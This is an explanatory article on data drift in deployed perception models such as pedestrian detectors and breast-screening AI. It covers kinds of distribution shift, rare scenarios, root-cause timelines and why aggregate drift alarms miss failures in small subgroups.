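# Data drift in deployed perception models and the slow diagnosis of failures in rare scenarios

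## What are data drift, rare scenarios and root causes?

A perception model is trained to judge what is present from sensor data, such as objects and their positions on a road or findings in a medical scan. Data drift is a change, after deployment, in the distribution of the data the model receives or in how those data relate to what is actually present. Rare scenarios are situations that make up a very small share of what a system encounters in use. Drift matters most in these scenarios because people have few chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

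Suppose a company runs a camera-based pedestrian detector for two years in a city with overcast winters, then moves it, with the same software, to a city whose long avenues face the setting sun. Nothing is different on most streets, but for half an hour on clear evenings the sun sits just above the road and washes out the image, and one evening the detector misses a person on a crossing. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of deliberately degraded driving clips, lists glare, motion blur and sensor noise among the conditions to which camera perception is highly sensitive. The company's engineers must still find out whether the move caused the miss, or whether the detector had always performed poorly in low sun and the old city had seldom exposed the problem.

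### What a perception model produces

A pedestrian detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a score between 0 and 1. Software then counts only the boxes that score above a threshold as detections. Other perception models return a class for every pixel, or a map of distances.

A deployed model's performance depends on its decision threshold as well as on how well it ranks cases. Mia, a commercial breast-screening product, combines four X-ray views into a single score and uses a preset threshold to decide which women to call back for further tests. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries et al., 2023) tested Mia on three years of images from a Scottish screening service. Mia scored a randomly chosen cancer case higher than a randomly chosen healthy case about 95% of the time. But at the preset threshold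 it would have called back 47.7% of the women, while the service had called back 5.0%.

Training needs labels, the correct answers that people or a trusted reference supply for recorded inputs. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers usually keep some recordings out of training. They use some of these, the validation set, to choose settings such as the threshold, and others, the test set, for the final score. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of difficult driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, splits its 4,021 segments into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

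A test score estimates performance only on data that resemble the test set. Google's mammography model did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a live trial at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift and that the threshold needed recalibration.

### Four kinds of shift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. P(X) describes which inputs arrive and how often, P(Y) how common each answer is, and P(Y|X) how probable each answer is for a given input. As DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, sets out, the joint distribution factors in two ways:

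P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | More images contain low sun; a washed-out pedestrian is still a pedestrian |
| Prior | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | A fleet moves from suburb to centre, where pedestrians are commoner but look the same |
| Concept | P(Y\|X) | Often P(X) | A city opens its red-painted bus lanes to all traffic, so the same image now needs the label "open lane" |
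| Subgroup | The share of each kind of case | The data within each kind | A fleet starts working at school-run hours and meets more stopped school buses |

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the formula for subgroup shift. The data follow a mixture, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), where pᵢ is the distribution of one kind of case and αᵢ is its share of the data. The shift changes the shares from αᵢ to βᵢ but leaves every pᵢ the same.

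Prior shift can also change P(Y|X), even when pedestrians look exactly as they did before. Suppose a dark smudge is nine times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when nobody is. If 10% of such locations hold a pedestrian, Bayes' theorem gives a 50% chance that the smudge is a person. If only 2% do, the chance falls to about 16%. The shift would hardly affect a clear, close view, because the evidence in it is strong enough to outweigh the prior. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct a classifier's outputs with the same theorem once the new class frequencies are known.

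The categories also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that the same change can satisfy the usual definitions of both prior and covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be distinguished from data alone. This is a practical obstacle for the company in the sunny city, because its unlabelled images can show that P(X) has changed, but not whether pedestrians have become more common or merely harder to see.

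*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* also distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the whole population, from local covariate shift, which affects only some regions of it. Low sun is an example of local shift because it changes how only a few streets look at certain hours.

Official usage varies. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, limits data drift to changes in the input distribution. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), written for an expert group at the UK regulator, classifies concept shift as "model drift" instead. Under both definitions, the reopened bus lane is not data drift, though the detector gets it wrong every time. The wider definition is safer for an investigator, who does not know at the start which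 factor changed. Rotalinti and colleagues also warn that worse performance does not by itself identify the kind of shift, and that several kinds can occur together.

### Failures that look like drift

A model can fail in a new city for reasons that have little to do with change in the world.

In the low-sun case, the most likely alternative to drift is a coverage gap, a hole in the training data from the start. Such gaps are common in public driving datasets. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) tabulates which datasets include night, rain, fog, snow, glare (including low sun) and wet roads. Of these conditions, the A9-Dataset, a roadside collection, covers only night and rain. If old recordings show that the detector also missed pedestrians on the first city's few bright evenings, the weakness predates the move, which only raised the exposure, meaning how often the system encountered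 the scenario. Drift and a coverage gap then both help explain the failures, and new training images would address the gap.

A regression is a loss of performance that comes from the developer's own update to the model rather than from a change in the world. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, can erase abilities it had before. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) measures this forgetting in driving models. Engineers can check for a regression directly by running the old and new versions on the same recordings.

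Sensor faults are harder to separate, because a scratched or dirty lens shifts P(X) just as a new city does, and DataEval lists degrading sensors among the ordinary sources of shift. The distinction matters because a dirty camera should be cleaned, not compensated for by retraining the model. A fault usually affects one vehicle but not others on the same street, although a whole batch of ageing cameras could affect many vehicles at once. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) adds controlled camera, lidar and radar occlusions to an existing driving dataset so that researchers can study such degradation separately.

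Misses can also cluster by chance. Suppose a detector has a miss rate of 2%, meaning it fails to detect 2% of the objects present. Over 50 independent encounters with low-sun pedestrians, it will miss at least one person about 64% of the time, and three or more about 8% of the time, even if nothing has changed. Three misses in a fortnight may therefore look like a pattern but be due to chance.

### When one component's update is another's drift

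Perception systems are usually chains of models. One model estimates distances, another uses those distances to find cars, and a third may use them to find pedestrians. When a component is upstream of others, meaning that its output feeds them, changing it alters the input of everything downstream, even if the road and the test recordings stay the same.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect in *Fixes That Fail*, using a system that derives depth from a pair of cameras and passes it to detectors of cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with a better one, whose average error was 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors on the new output. With one type of detector, average precision, a score where higher is better, still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for cars and from 34.42 to 27.64 for pedestrians. In their analysis, the car score probably fell because the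 new depth model was more accurate close to the camera but less accurate far away, where most cars are. The pedestrian loss had a different source, since the better depth model did help when the researchers trained the pedestrian detector only on people within 20 metres. In a deployed system, the team that owns the detector may not retrain it, or even know that the depth model has changed. The change in depth output is drift in the detector's input, and the resulting loss of accuracy is a regression in the system as a whole.

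The upstream component can also belong to another company. In the Scottish mammography data, four of the five X-ray machines received new software during the study, each on a different date, while Mia stayed the same. De Vries and colleagues were already using a threshold adjusted to the site when they saw each upgraded machine's results change suddenly. Mia's monthly call-back rate rose from between 8% and 13% with the old software to between 24% and 39% with the new, while the human reader's rate barely changed. The different upgrade dates are strong evidence that the software caused the rise, because a change in the women attending is unlikely to have followed the upgrade schedule from machine to machine.

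### Two meanings of "rare"

A scenario can be rare because a system seldom encounters it or because the training data contain few examples of it. Many writers use "long tail" or "corner case" for both without distinguishing them.

Xu and colleagues measured how common the first kind is. They used automatic rules to pick out 6,888 miles of unusual scenes from 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or about 0.03% of all the driving.

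Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define the second kind. A newly observed input x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if its probability under the training data D is close to zero:

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

Corner cases can be semantic or co-variate. In a semantic corner case, the object itself is unfamiliar, such as an aeroplane on a road when the training data contain none. In a co-variate corner case, familiar objects appear under unfamiliar conditions, such as fog or, in the running example, low sun. The definition depends on what the training data contain, not on risk. A child stepping out from behind a parked car is dangerous, but it is not a corner case if the training data contain many such scenes.

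A scenario can be rare on the road but common in a model's training data, or the reverse. Waymo's unusual scenes are extremely rare on the road, yet a model trained on the published collection has seen thousands of them. *nuReasoning* (2026), another curated set, leaves out normal driving entirely and is weighted heavily towards roadworks. Night driving is routine for any evening taxi fleet, but *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classes it as long-tail because 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, were recorded in daylight. Night driving would not pass the stricter test of Schmidt and colleagues, because the remaining 12% is well above zero. Their own example is the traffic jam, which an earlier taxonomy lists as an anomaly even though certain BMW and Daimler automated driving systems work only in traffic jams.

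A developer can apply the data-based definition without imagining every odd event in advance, but it has two weaknesses. First, taken literally, it gives almost every new photograph a probability near zero, since no two images match pixel for pixel. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have to estimate density from a network's internal features, and whether an image counts as a corner case depends on those features. Second, under their definition, a condition stops being a corner case once the model has trained on it, but a detector trained on a handful of low-sun images may still fail in low sun.

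### The operational design domain

Developers limit a driving system to the conditions for which they designed it, called its operational design domain (ODD). These conditions include road types, areas, weather and often speed or time of day. The term has legal weight. The European Commission, for example, defines automated valet parking as a parking feature that works within an ODD. According to UN News (2026), a UN forum adopted rules in June that require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, adds that this standard applies inside the ODD. A related draft regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object.

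Drift can happen without a vehicle leaving its ODD. An ODD of "city streets, daylight, dry weather" covers both cities in the example, even when the sun shines down an avenue. The company could add a limit on sun angle, but only after someone identified sun angle as the problem.

### Root cause and the six-point timeline

The root cause of a failure is the factor whose correction would have prevented it and would keep it from recurring. If a model misses a pedestrian in low sun, the sun triggers the failure but is not the root cause, because it can't be corrected. The root cause might be a lack of training images with low sun, a detection threshold set too high for washed-out scenes, or an operational design domain (ODD) that should have excluded that street at that hour.

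The timeline of such a failure has six points: onset, first failure, pattern noticed, cause established, fix deployed and fix confirmed. There are five delays between them.

| Delay | From | To | In the low-sun case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | Onset | First failure | The detector works in the new city until a pedestrian and the glare coincide |
| Detection delay | First failure | Pattern noticed | Separate misses sit in separate reports until someone connects them |
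| Diagnosis delay | Pattern noticed | Cause established | Engineers test drift against a coverage gap, a regression, a sensor fault and chance |
| Repair delay | Cause established | Fix deployed | The company collects and labels images, retrains, tests and releases |
| Confirmation delay | Fix deployed | Fix confirmed | The fleet meets enough low-sun pedestrians to show that the miss rate has fallen |

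Of the six, onset is the hardest to date. Rotalinti and colleagues note that an abrupt drift can appear within days or weeks, whereas a gradual one may take five to ten years and have no clear first day. For a coverage gap, the natural choice is the day the system entered service, because nothing changed afterwards. For both drift and coverage gaps, investigators can usually date the onset only once they know the cause.

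## How does drift make a perception model fail in rare scenarios?

A detector's overall miss rate is an average over the scenarios it meets, weighted by how often it meets each one:

R = Σₛ wₛ mₛ

Here wₛ is the share of exposure that falls in scenario s (the shares add up to 1), and mₛ is the miss rate within that scenario. Drift can raise R by making a scenario with a high miss rate more common, by making the model worse at a scenario, or by adding a new scenario. The formula counts every miss equally, so to estimate harm, an analyst would also multiply each term by the typical severity of a miss in that scenario.

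### Three routes to the same total

Take the pedestrian detector that moved to the sunny city, and suppose for simplicity that every frame contains one pedestrian. The detector misses 20% of pedestrians in glare and 1% elsewhere. In the old city, glare affected 0.5% of frames:

R = 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%

In the new city it affects 2%:

R = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 1.4%

After the move, misses in glare rise from 100 to 400 per 100,000 frames because glare is more common, not because the detector has become worse at handling it. Misses everywhere else fall slightly, from 995 to 980. The overall miss rate therefore rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

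Quite different changes can produce almost the same total. Each row below takes the overall miss rate from about 1.1% to about 1.4%.

| Route | What changes | Misses in that scenario per 100,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario becomes more common | Glare rises from 0.5% to 2% of frames | 100 → 400 |
| The model becomes worse at it | The miss rate in glare rises from 20% to 80% | 100 → 400 |
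| A new scenario appears | Smoke fills 0.3% of frames, and the model misses everyone in it | 0 → 300 |

A model whose parameters never change can still become worse at a scenario when the images of that scenario change. The sun may sit lower in winter, or dirt on the lens may spread sunlight across more of the image. A developer's update can also change the images.

The miss rate in a scenario also depends on the detector. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) compares three vehicle detectors on the same labelled roads, and two meet the same accuracy requirement where the third does not. A developer therefore cannot rely on another company's miss rate for glare, and has no miss rate to use for weather that nobody has tested.

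### Few examples to learn from

Training reduces a model's average error over the training images, so a scenario influences the result roughly in proportion to its share of those images. Many road scenarios have a tiny share. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), people inspected all 423,798 images from 11 public driving datasets and marked 90 uncommon kinds of object and scene, such as animals, wheelchairs and vehicles with flashing emergency lights. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one in 1,300. Some appear in fewer than 50, and a model could fail on every image of such a class while its average error hardly changed.

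Scarcity seems to matter more once conditions worsen. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They then tested them, without further training, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Compared with clear days, average precision fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog.

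The averages hide large differences between kinds of object. These are the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather:

| Class | Labelled examples in training | Examples in the night test | Miss rate, clear day | Miss rate, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 2,000 | 24% | 40% |
| Person | 16,784 | 829 | 45% | 64% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 22 | 41% | 77% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 57 | 44% | 83% |

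The fewer examples a class had in training, the more its miss rate rose after dark. The rate rose by 16 percentage points for cars and 40 for buses. This fits the scarcity explanation but does not prove it. There are only four classes, and the truck figure is based on just 22 trucks, of which the detector found 5. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences to size, shape and contrast. The clear and night images also come from different datasets, so the streets and cameras changed along with the light. In fog, YOLO11m scored higher on buses than on clear days, but the fog test contained only 23 buses.

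### Cues that hold only in common conditions

A model can learn to rely on any feature that helps on most of its training images, including features that bad weather removes. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) argues that this is the weakness of fast detectors such as YOLOv8. These detectors identify objects from small neighbourhoods of the image and depend heavily on fine texture and sharp edges, which fog and glare blur. A person looking at the same image can still infer a car from its lane and the pair of lights in front of it.

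They tested the idea on their own drives, which cover 25 combinations of route, weather and light, with 30 hand-labelled images for each. On a foggy highway, YOLOv8 scored 16.8 out of 100 on a strict version of average precision. SAM3, a much larger model that can relate distant parts of an image to one another, scored 55.7 on the same images. This result is consistent with their explanation, but SAM3 also had far more training data, which may account for some or all of the difference.

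YOLOv8's best score in any condition, 53.1, also came in fog, on rural roads. Some of the gap may be chance, since each condition had only 30 images, but "fog" is evidently too broad a scenario to have one miss rate. That may help explain why fog hurt performance so little in the tests by Mahin and colleagues. Glare is probably too broad as well, because a low sun behind a distant pedestrian on a fast road is a different problem from a low sun beside a near one.

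### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

Ordinary training does little to teach a detector to lower its confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions, so the rest of the system may get no warning when those conditions occur. Training raises the scores of correct boxes on the training images, but it includes no examples of other conditions from which the model could learn to lower its scores.

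Mahin and colleagues used the expected calibration error to measure how closely each detector's confidence matched its accuracy. They sorted detections into bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between each bin's average confidence and the share of its detections that were correct, giving more weight to bins with more detections. A detector scores 0 if the two match in every bin, so that boxes with 80% confidence, for example, are correct 80% of the time. DETR's error rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night, and Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. The other three detectors, all YOLO models, stayed below 0.03 in every condition.

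But calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector produces. A missed bus has no box and therefore no confidence score. At night, YOLO11m's scores were well calibrated for the boxes it produced, with an error of 0.014, even though it missed 83% of the buses.

### From a missed frame to a late brake

A vehicle uses several frames to decide whether to brake. A tracker links detections of the same object across successive frames, and a prediction module uses the resulting path to estimate where the object will go. Suppose the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm a pedestrian. If misses are independent between frames, a 1% miss rate gives a 97% chance of detecting the pedestrian in all of any given three frames. The 20% miss rate in glare reduces that chance to 51%. Real glare is worse than this calculation suggests because it lasts for many frames and the misses cluster.

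Detection also becomes less reliable with distance. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) show a detector following a car on a highway. Its confidence stays above 0.90 when the car is close, but beyond about 70 metres it fluctuates and at one point drops to 0.24. With a detection threshold of 0.4, the detector therefore repeatedly loses the car and detects it again. They propose measuring the farthest distance at which a detection is still dependable. For each distance, they multiply the model's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one, then find the farthest distance at which this product is likely enough to exceed a chosen value.

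To test the measure, they drove towards a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test road in Virginia, where equipment produced rain at 64 millimetres an hour. With both the required value and the required probability set at 0.5, Grounding DINO, a large detector that takes text prompts, could detect the car only from a substantially shorter distance in daytime rain than in clear daylight. Because the water was real and the targets were the same, the rain is a much more convincing cause of the difference than it would be in a comparison between two datasets.

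A shorter range matters when it falls below the distance the vehicle needs to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues examined this for stop signs. They ran five detectors on the same images and required their average confidence to reach 0.75 before the vehicle came within its stopping distance, which was 25.55 metres at 30 miles per hour on a dry road. Most of the work used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, but the last row of the table below comes from a real car travelling at 25 miles per hour, whose stopping distance was 19 metres.

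| Conditions | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | About 13.5 m |
| Night, heavy rain, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Clear weather, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Real road, person partly hiding the sign | 0.00 | About 13 m |

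In every row, the detectors recognised the sign too late for a comfortable stop. On the real road, none of the five detected the sign at 19 metres, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the error.

Confidence can also drop sharply after starting high. In another real drive, at 10 miles per hour, average confidence was above 0.75 from about 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before recovering. Vassilev and colleagues warn that control software might respond to such a drop by releasing the brakes.

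Some newer systems have no separate tracker to pass errors to. One example is the vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and text into a driving plan. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tests such models on 688 scenes and controls which part of the image is degraded. The collision figure was 16.1 with clean images and 16.0 in a repeat run. Glare over the hazard raised it to 19.9, while equally severe glare elsewhere in the image gave 15.7. The effect therefore depended on where the glare fell, which a count of glare-affected frames would not show.

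### What simulated drift can establish

Much of this evidence comes from simulation because it lets a researcher change the sunlight and nothing else. In *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving*, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv8 on CARLA images of speed-limit and stop signs, then tested it on 600 images with altered daylight, changed sign shapes or added random noise. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 81.3%. The accuracy of a second network, which only classifies cropped signs, fell from 99.4% to 95.2%. Much of YOLOv8's loss may therefore come from locating signs rather than classifying them.

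These numbers depend on what the researchers chose to simulate. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's weather is simplified, its images are not photorealistic, and its cameras stay sharp at speeds that would blur a real image. Their two real drives are too few to estimate rates. The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs, so rendered streets were unfamiliar to them. They still passed the test comfortably in clear simulated weather with an unobstructed sign, so rendering alone was not enough to make them fail.

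A fix that works in the simulator may not work on the road. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding drifted images to the training set raised precision, the share of detections that are correct, from 58.3% to 97.5%. The test used only four images of each sign, and the training and test images came from the same simulator. In their 2025 paper, the researchers conceded that training on the drift they had imagined could not guarantee good performance on the road.

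Simulation is good evidence that a condition raises mₛ, but it gives only a rough estimate of how high mₛ is on real roads. It cannot supply wₛ, because the researcher decides how often each condition occurs in the simulation.

### The Zoox smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, entered an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not yet coned off. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed under guidance from a remote worker. No one was injured. Zoox acknowledged in its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It recalled all 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

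The case looks like the third route, a new scenario, but the filing does not confirm this. Zoox left the cause field blank. It described the update as an enhancement of an existing ability to detect smoke, so smoke was not entirely new to the software. A coverage gap would explain the failure as well as a change in the world would. Zoox searched its records and found no other event of this kind, and one failure is very little evidence for estimating a miss rate.

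A week before the recall, the top US vehicle-safety official told self-driving companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A regulator who receives reports from all the companies may already be familiar with a scenario that one company has met only once.

### Would more data or larger models solve it?

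If a perception model fails in rare scenarios because it has seen too few examples, it could be trained on more of them or replaced with a foundation model, a large model that has already learned from a very broad collection of data. Results from Gohari and colleagues support both approaches. Averaged over their adverse conditions, the foundation model SAM3 scored 56.1 and the smaller YOLOv8 scored 34.2. SAM3 is too slow to run in a moving car, so they used it to label the rest of their recordings automatically and trained YOLOv8 further on those labels. YOLOv8's average rose to 50.2. On residential streets in direct sunlight, the closest match to the low-sun example, it gained 32.7 points and nearly matched SAM3.

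This is probably the most optimistic estimate of the gain. The researchers kept the hand-labelled test images out of training, but the training images came from the same recordings and often showed the same streets in the same weather. A company could not expect as large a gain in a city it had never filmed.

Some conditions were also hard for every model. On unlit highways, SAM3 scored 26.8, Co-DETR, another large model, scored 25.6, and YOLOv8 scored 12.9. Darkness removes contrast and speed adds blur, so the camera records too little information for any model to work with. Gohari and colleagues conclude that vehicles need lidar or radar as well as cameras. SAM3 did better than YOLOv8 in nearly every condition, but its scores varied by about as many points, though by less relative to its higher average.

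Collecting enough examples of a rare class takes a lot of labor. If a class appears in 50 of 344,966 images, a developer who gathers images in the same way needs about 6.9 million to obtain 1,000 examples. The annotators for Embacher and colleagues spent more than a minute on each image. Even at one minute each, annotating 6.9 million images would take about 115,000 hours.

A search tool that found rare images in unlabelled recordings would avoid most of that work. Embacher and colleagues built their collection to test such tools, and large pretrained models did badly. They scored the models on a scale where 100% means every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. The best model, using a text description and no extra training, scored 14.27%. Further training on the collection improved another model from 9.14% to 12.06%. Small objects were especially hard to find. Some errors would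 also mislead an engineer studying the effects of weather. For example, a search for fog could return pictures taken through a dirty windscreen.

Even with better search, the developer would still need to know what to search for. The sunny-city company can collect low-sun images once someone suspects that the sun is causing the failures. Until then, a larger dataset from its old city would still contain almost entirely images of overcast streets.

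## Why do overall accuracy and ordinary drift alarms miss the problem?

The obvious warning sign for the company in the sunny city is its overall miss rate, but that figure can stay still while the detector gets much worse in glare. Suppose glare fills 0.5% of frames. A software update doubles the miss rate in glare from 20% to 40%, and trims the miss rate everywhere else from 1% to 0.9%. The totals are:

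Before: 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.010 ≈ 1.1%

After: 0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.009 ≈ 1.1%

They differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so an engineer who watched only the total would see nothing wrong.

More often, nothing offsets the extra misses, and the overall error rate rises only slightly. If a scenario makes up 2% of cases, a model that starts failing at it every time raises the overall error rate by at most 2 percentage points.

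### Four drift alarms and a small subgroup

In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard alarms can detect such a small signal. They generated records of imaginary loan applicants, each with nine attributes such as salary, age and postcode, and used a rule to determine who got the loan. They trained a small decision tree on 10,000 records, then gave it 200 further batches of 1,000. They did 100 runs for each subgroup size, from 1% to 100% of the population. In half of those runs, they gradually replaced the rule with a different one, but only for a randomly chosen subgroup of that size, such as applicants in one age and salary band. They used the other runs, which had no drift, to count false alarms.

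The four alarms all watch a stream of right and wrong answers, so they need labels.

| Detector | What it tracks | When it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DDM (Drift Detection Method) | The running error rate | The rate plus its standard deviation reaches the lowest earlier rate plus three standard deviations |
| EDDM (Early DDM) | The number of cases between one error and the next | The gaps become much shorter |
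| HDDM (Hoeffding DDM) | The average error in recent data against older data | The difference exceeds Hoeffding's bound, a limit on how far an average is likely to stray by chance |
| FHDDM (Fast HDDM) | The same, over a short sliding window | The same bound, applied to fewer cases so that it reacts sooner |

All four drift detectors were nearly perfect when the drifting subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, and none was satisfactory below that. The errors were missed drifts, while false alarms hardly varied with subgroup size. DDM improved earliest as the subgroups grew, while EDDM still performed poorly on fairly large ones. In the study's example, accuracy drops to zero within a subgroup making up 2% of the data, and overall accuracy falls by about 2%.

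A failure in a rare scenario can raise the overall error rate too little to trigger an alarm. If a model has a 1% error rate and a scenario that makes up 0.1% of cases starts failing at 2% instead of 1%, the overall rate rises to only 1.001%. After 100,000 cases, the standard deviation of the rate is about 0.03 percentage points, and DDM signals drift only when the current rate plus its standard deviation reaches about 1.09%. A test based on Hoeffding's bound is even less sensitive. With a window of 1,000 cases and a false-alarm chance of one in 10,000, it would not raise an alarm until the error rate changed by nearly 7 percentage points.

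The dilution seen with loan records also occurs with camera images, because it is arithmetic on right and wrong answers, whatever the input. The 10% threshold does not carry over, since it depends on how long the stream is, how noisy the task is and how badly the model fails on the subgroup. Loan records are also independent of one another, whereas successive video frames often show the same pedestrian. Nor does an image have a field that records low sun, the way a table has a column for age. The benchmark's subgroup sizes probably make monitoring look easier than it would be on the road, since the smallest subgroup is 1% of the data, while the unusual scenes that Waymo's researchers kept were about 0.03% of all driving.

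Even when such an alarm sounds, it reveals little about the cause. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) shows that detectors of this kind label every alarm as concept shift, although they also fire when only the inputs have changed. Detectors that monitor the inputs miss every pure concept shift.

### How many encounters does a test need?

A better alarm rule can't recover a signal that the data do not contain. The limit depends on test power, the probability that a test raises an alarm when a real change of a given size has occurred. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₀ to p₁, when the old rate is already known, a test needs roughly this many independent encounters:

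n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power.

Suppose the failure rate in one scenario doubles from 1% to 2%. The formula gives 792 encounters with that scenario, or about 800. Engineers would expect 8 failures among them at the old rate and 16 at the new rate. If the scenario makes up 0.1% of all encounters, the fleet needs about 800,000 encounters in total to collect those 800.

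Suppose the engineers watch only the overall failure rate, and everything else also fails 1% of the time. That rate rises from 1% to 1.001%. The difference in the denominator is a thousand times smaller, and because the formula squares it, n comes to about 610 million.

| Scenario's share of encounters | Total encounters needed, scenario measured separately | Total encounters needed, only the overall rate watched |
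|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 63,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 6.1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | 610 million |

Each time a scenario becomes ten times rarer, detecting a failure in it takes ten times as long if its accuracy is measured separately, and about a hundred times as long if only overall accuracy is measured.

Assuming one relevant encounter per mile, a fleet of 100 vehicles that each cover 200 miles a day would need 0.8 million miles, or 40 days, to detect the problem if it measured the scenario separately. If it watched only the overall rate, it would need about 610 million miles, or 84 years. With ten encounters per mile, the figures fall to 4 days and a little over 8 years. Engineers would need to label only about 800 encounters if they can pick out the scenario, but all 610 million if they can't.

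These numbers are optimistic in some ways. Twenty frames of one pedestrian are closer to one encounter than to twenty. The company also seldom knows the old rate for a rare scenario. If it has to estimate that rate from an equally large earlier sample, it needs about 1,800 encounters from each period instead of 800 from one. But a collapse is much easier to detect than a doubling of the rate. If the detector began to miss every pedestrian in the 0.1% scenario, the change would show in the overall rate after about 64,000 encounters, by which time the detector would have missed about 64 people in that scenario.

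### Monitoring each slice

Measuring every slice separately is a natural solution and now a standard technique. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists slice-level detection as a way to find failures that aggregate results hide. In medicine, the slices are often known in advance. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracks the share of cancers found in each patient subgroup with a CUSUM chart, which adds up small shortfalls and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. In its simulations, the charts caught lasting drops quickly with few false alarms.

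When nobody has chosen the slices, software can enumerate them. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, propose a method called DriftInspector that does this with labelled data. Each case carries a description made of attributes, which for a road image might be "dusk, wet road, city centre". The software lists every combination of attribute values that covers at least a set share of the training data, known as the minimum support. After deployment it compares a reference window of data, from when the model worked as expected, with the current window. For each subgroup it counts the correct answers, a, and the wrong ones, b, and estimates accuracy as

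μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

The added constants keep a subgroup with three cases from scoring a perfect 100% or 0%. The software then computes Welch's t, the change in accuracy divided by its uncertainty:

t = |μ_R − μ_C| / √(ν_R + ν_C)

R and C mark the reference and current windows, and ν, the variance of each estimate, shrinks as the subgroup grows. If t exceeds 5 in any subgroup, the software reports drift and names the subgroup.

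In one test, the researchers trained a network to predict one of the yes-or-no attributes, such as "wavy hair", that label the celebrity photographs in CelebA, a public dataset. They then blurred the pictures of one subgroup at a time. DriftInspector missed 1.8% of these drifts and raised no false alarms. Among the methods that monitor overall accuracy, DDM missed 12.1% and HDDM 20.8%. Page-Hinkley missed only 1.5%, but it raised a false alarm in 57% of the runs without drift. In a test on census records, where the researchers altered the labels instead, DriftInspector missed 14.6% of drifts and DDM 25.3%.

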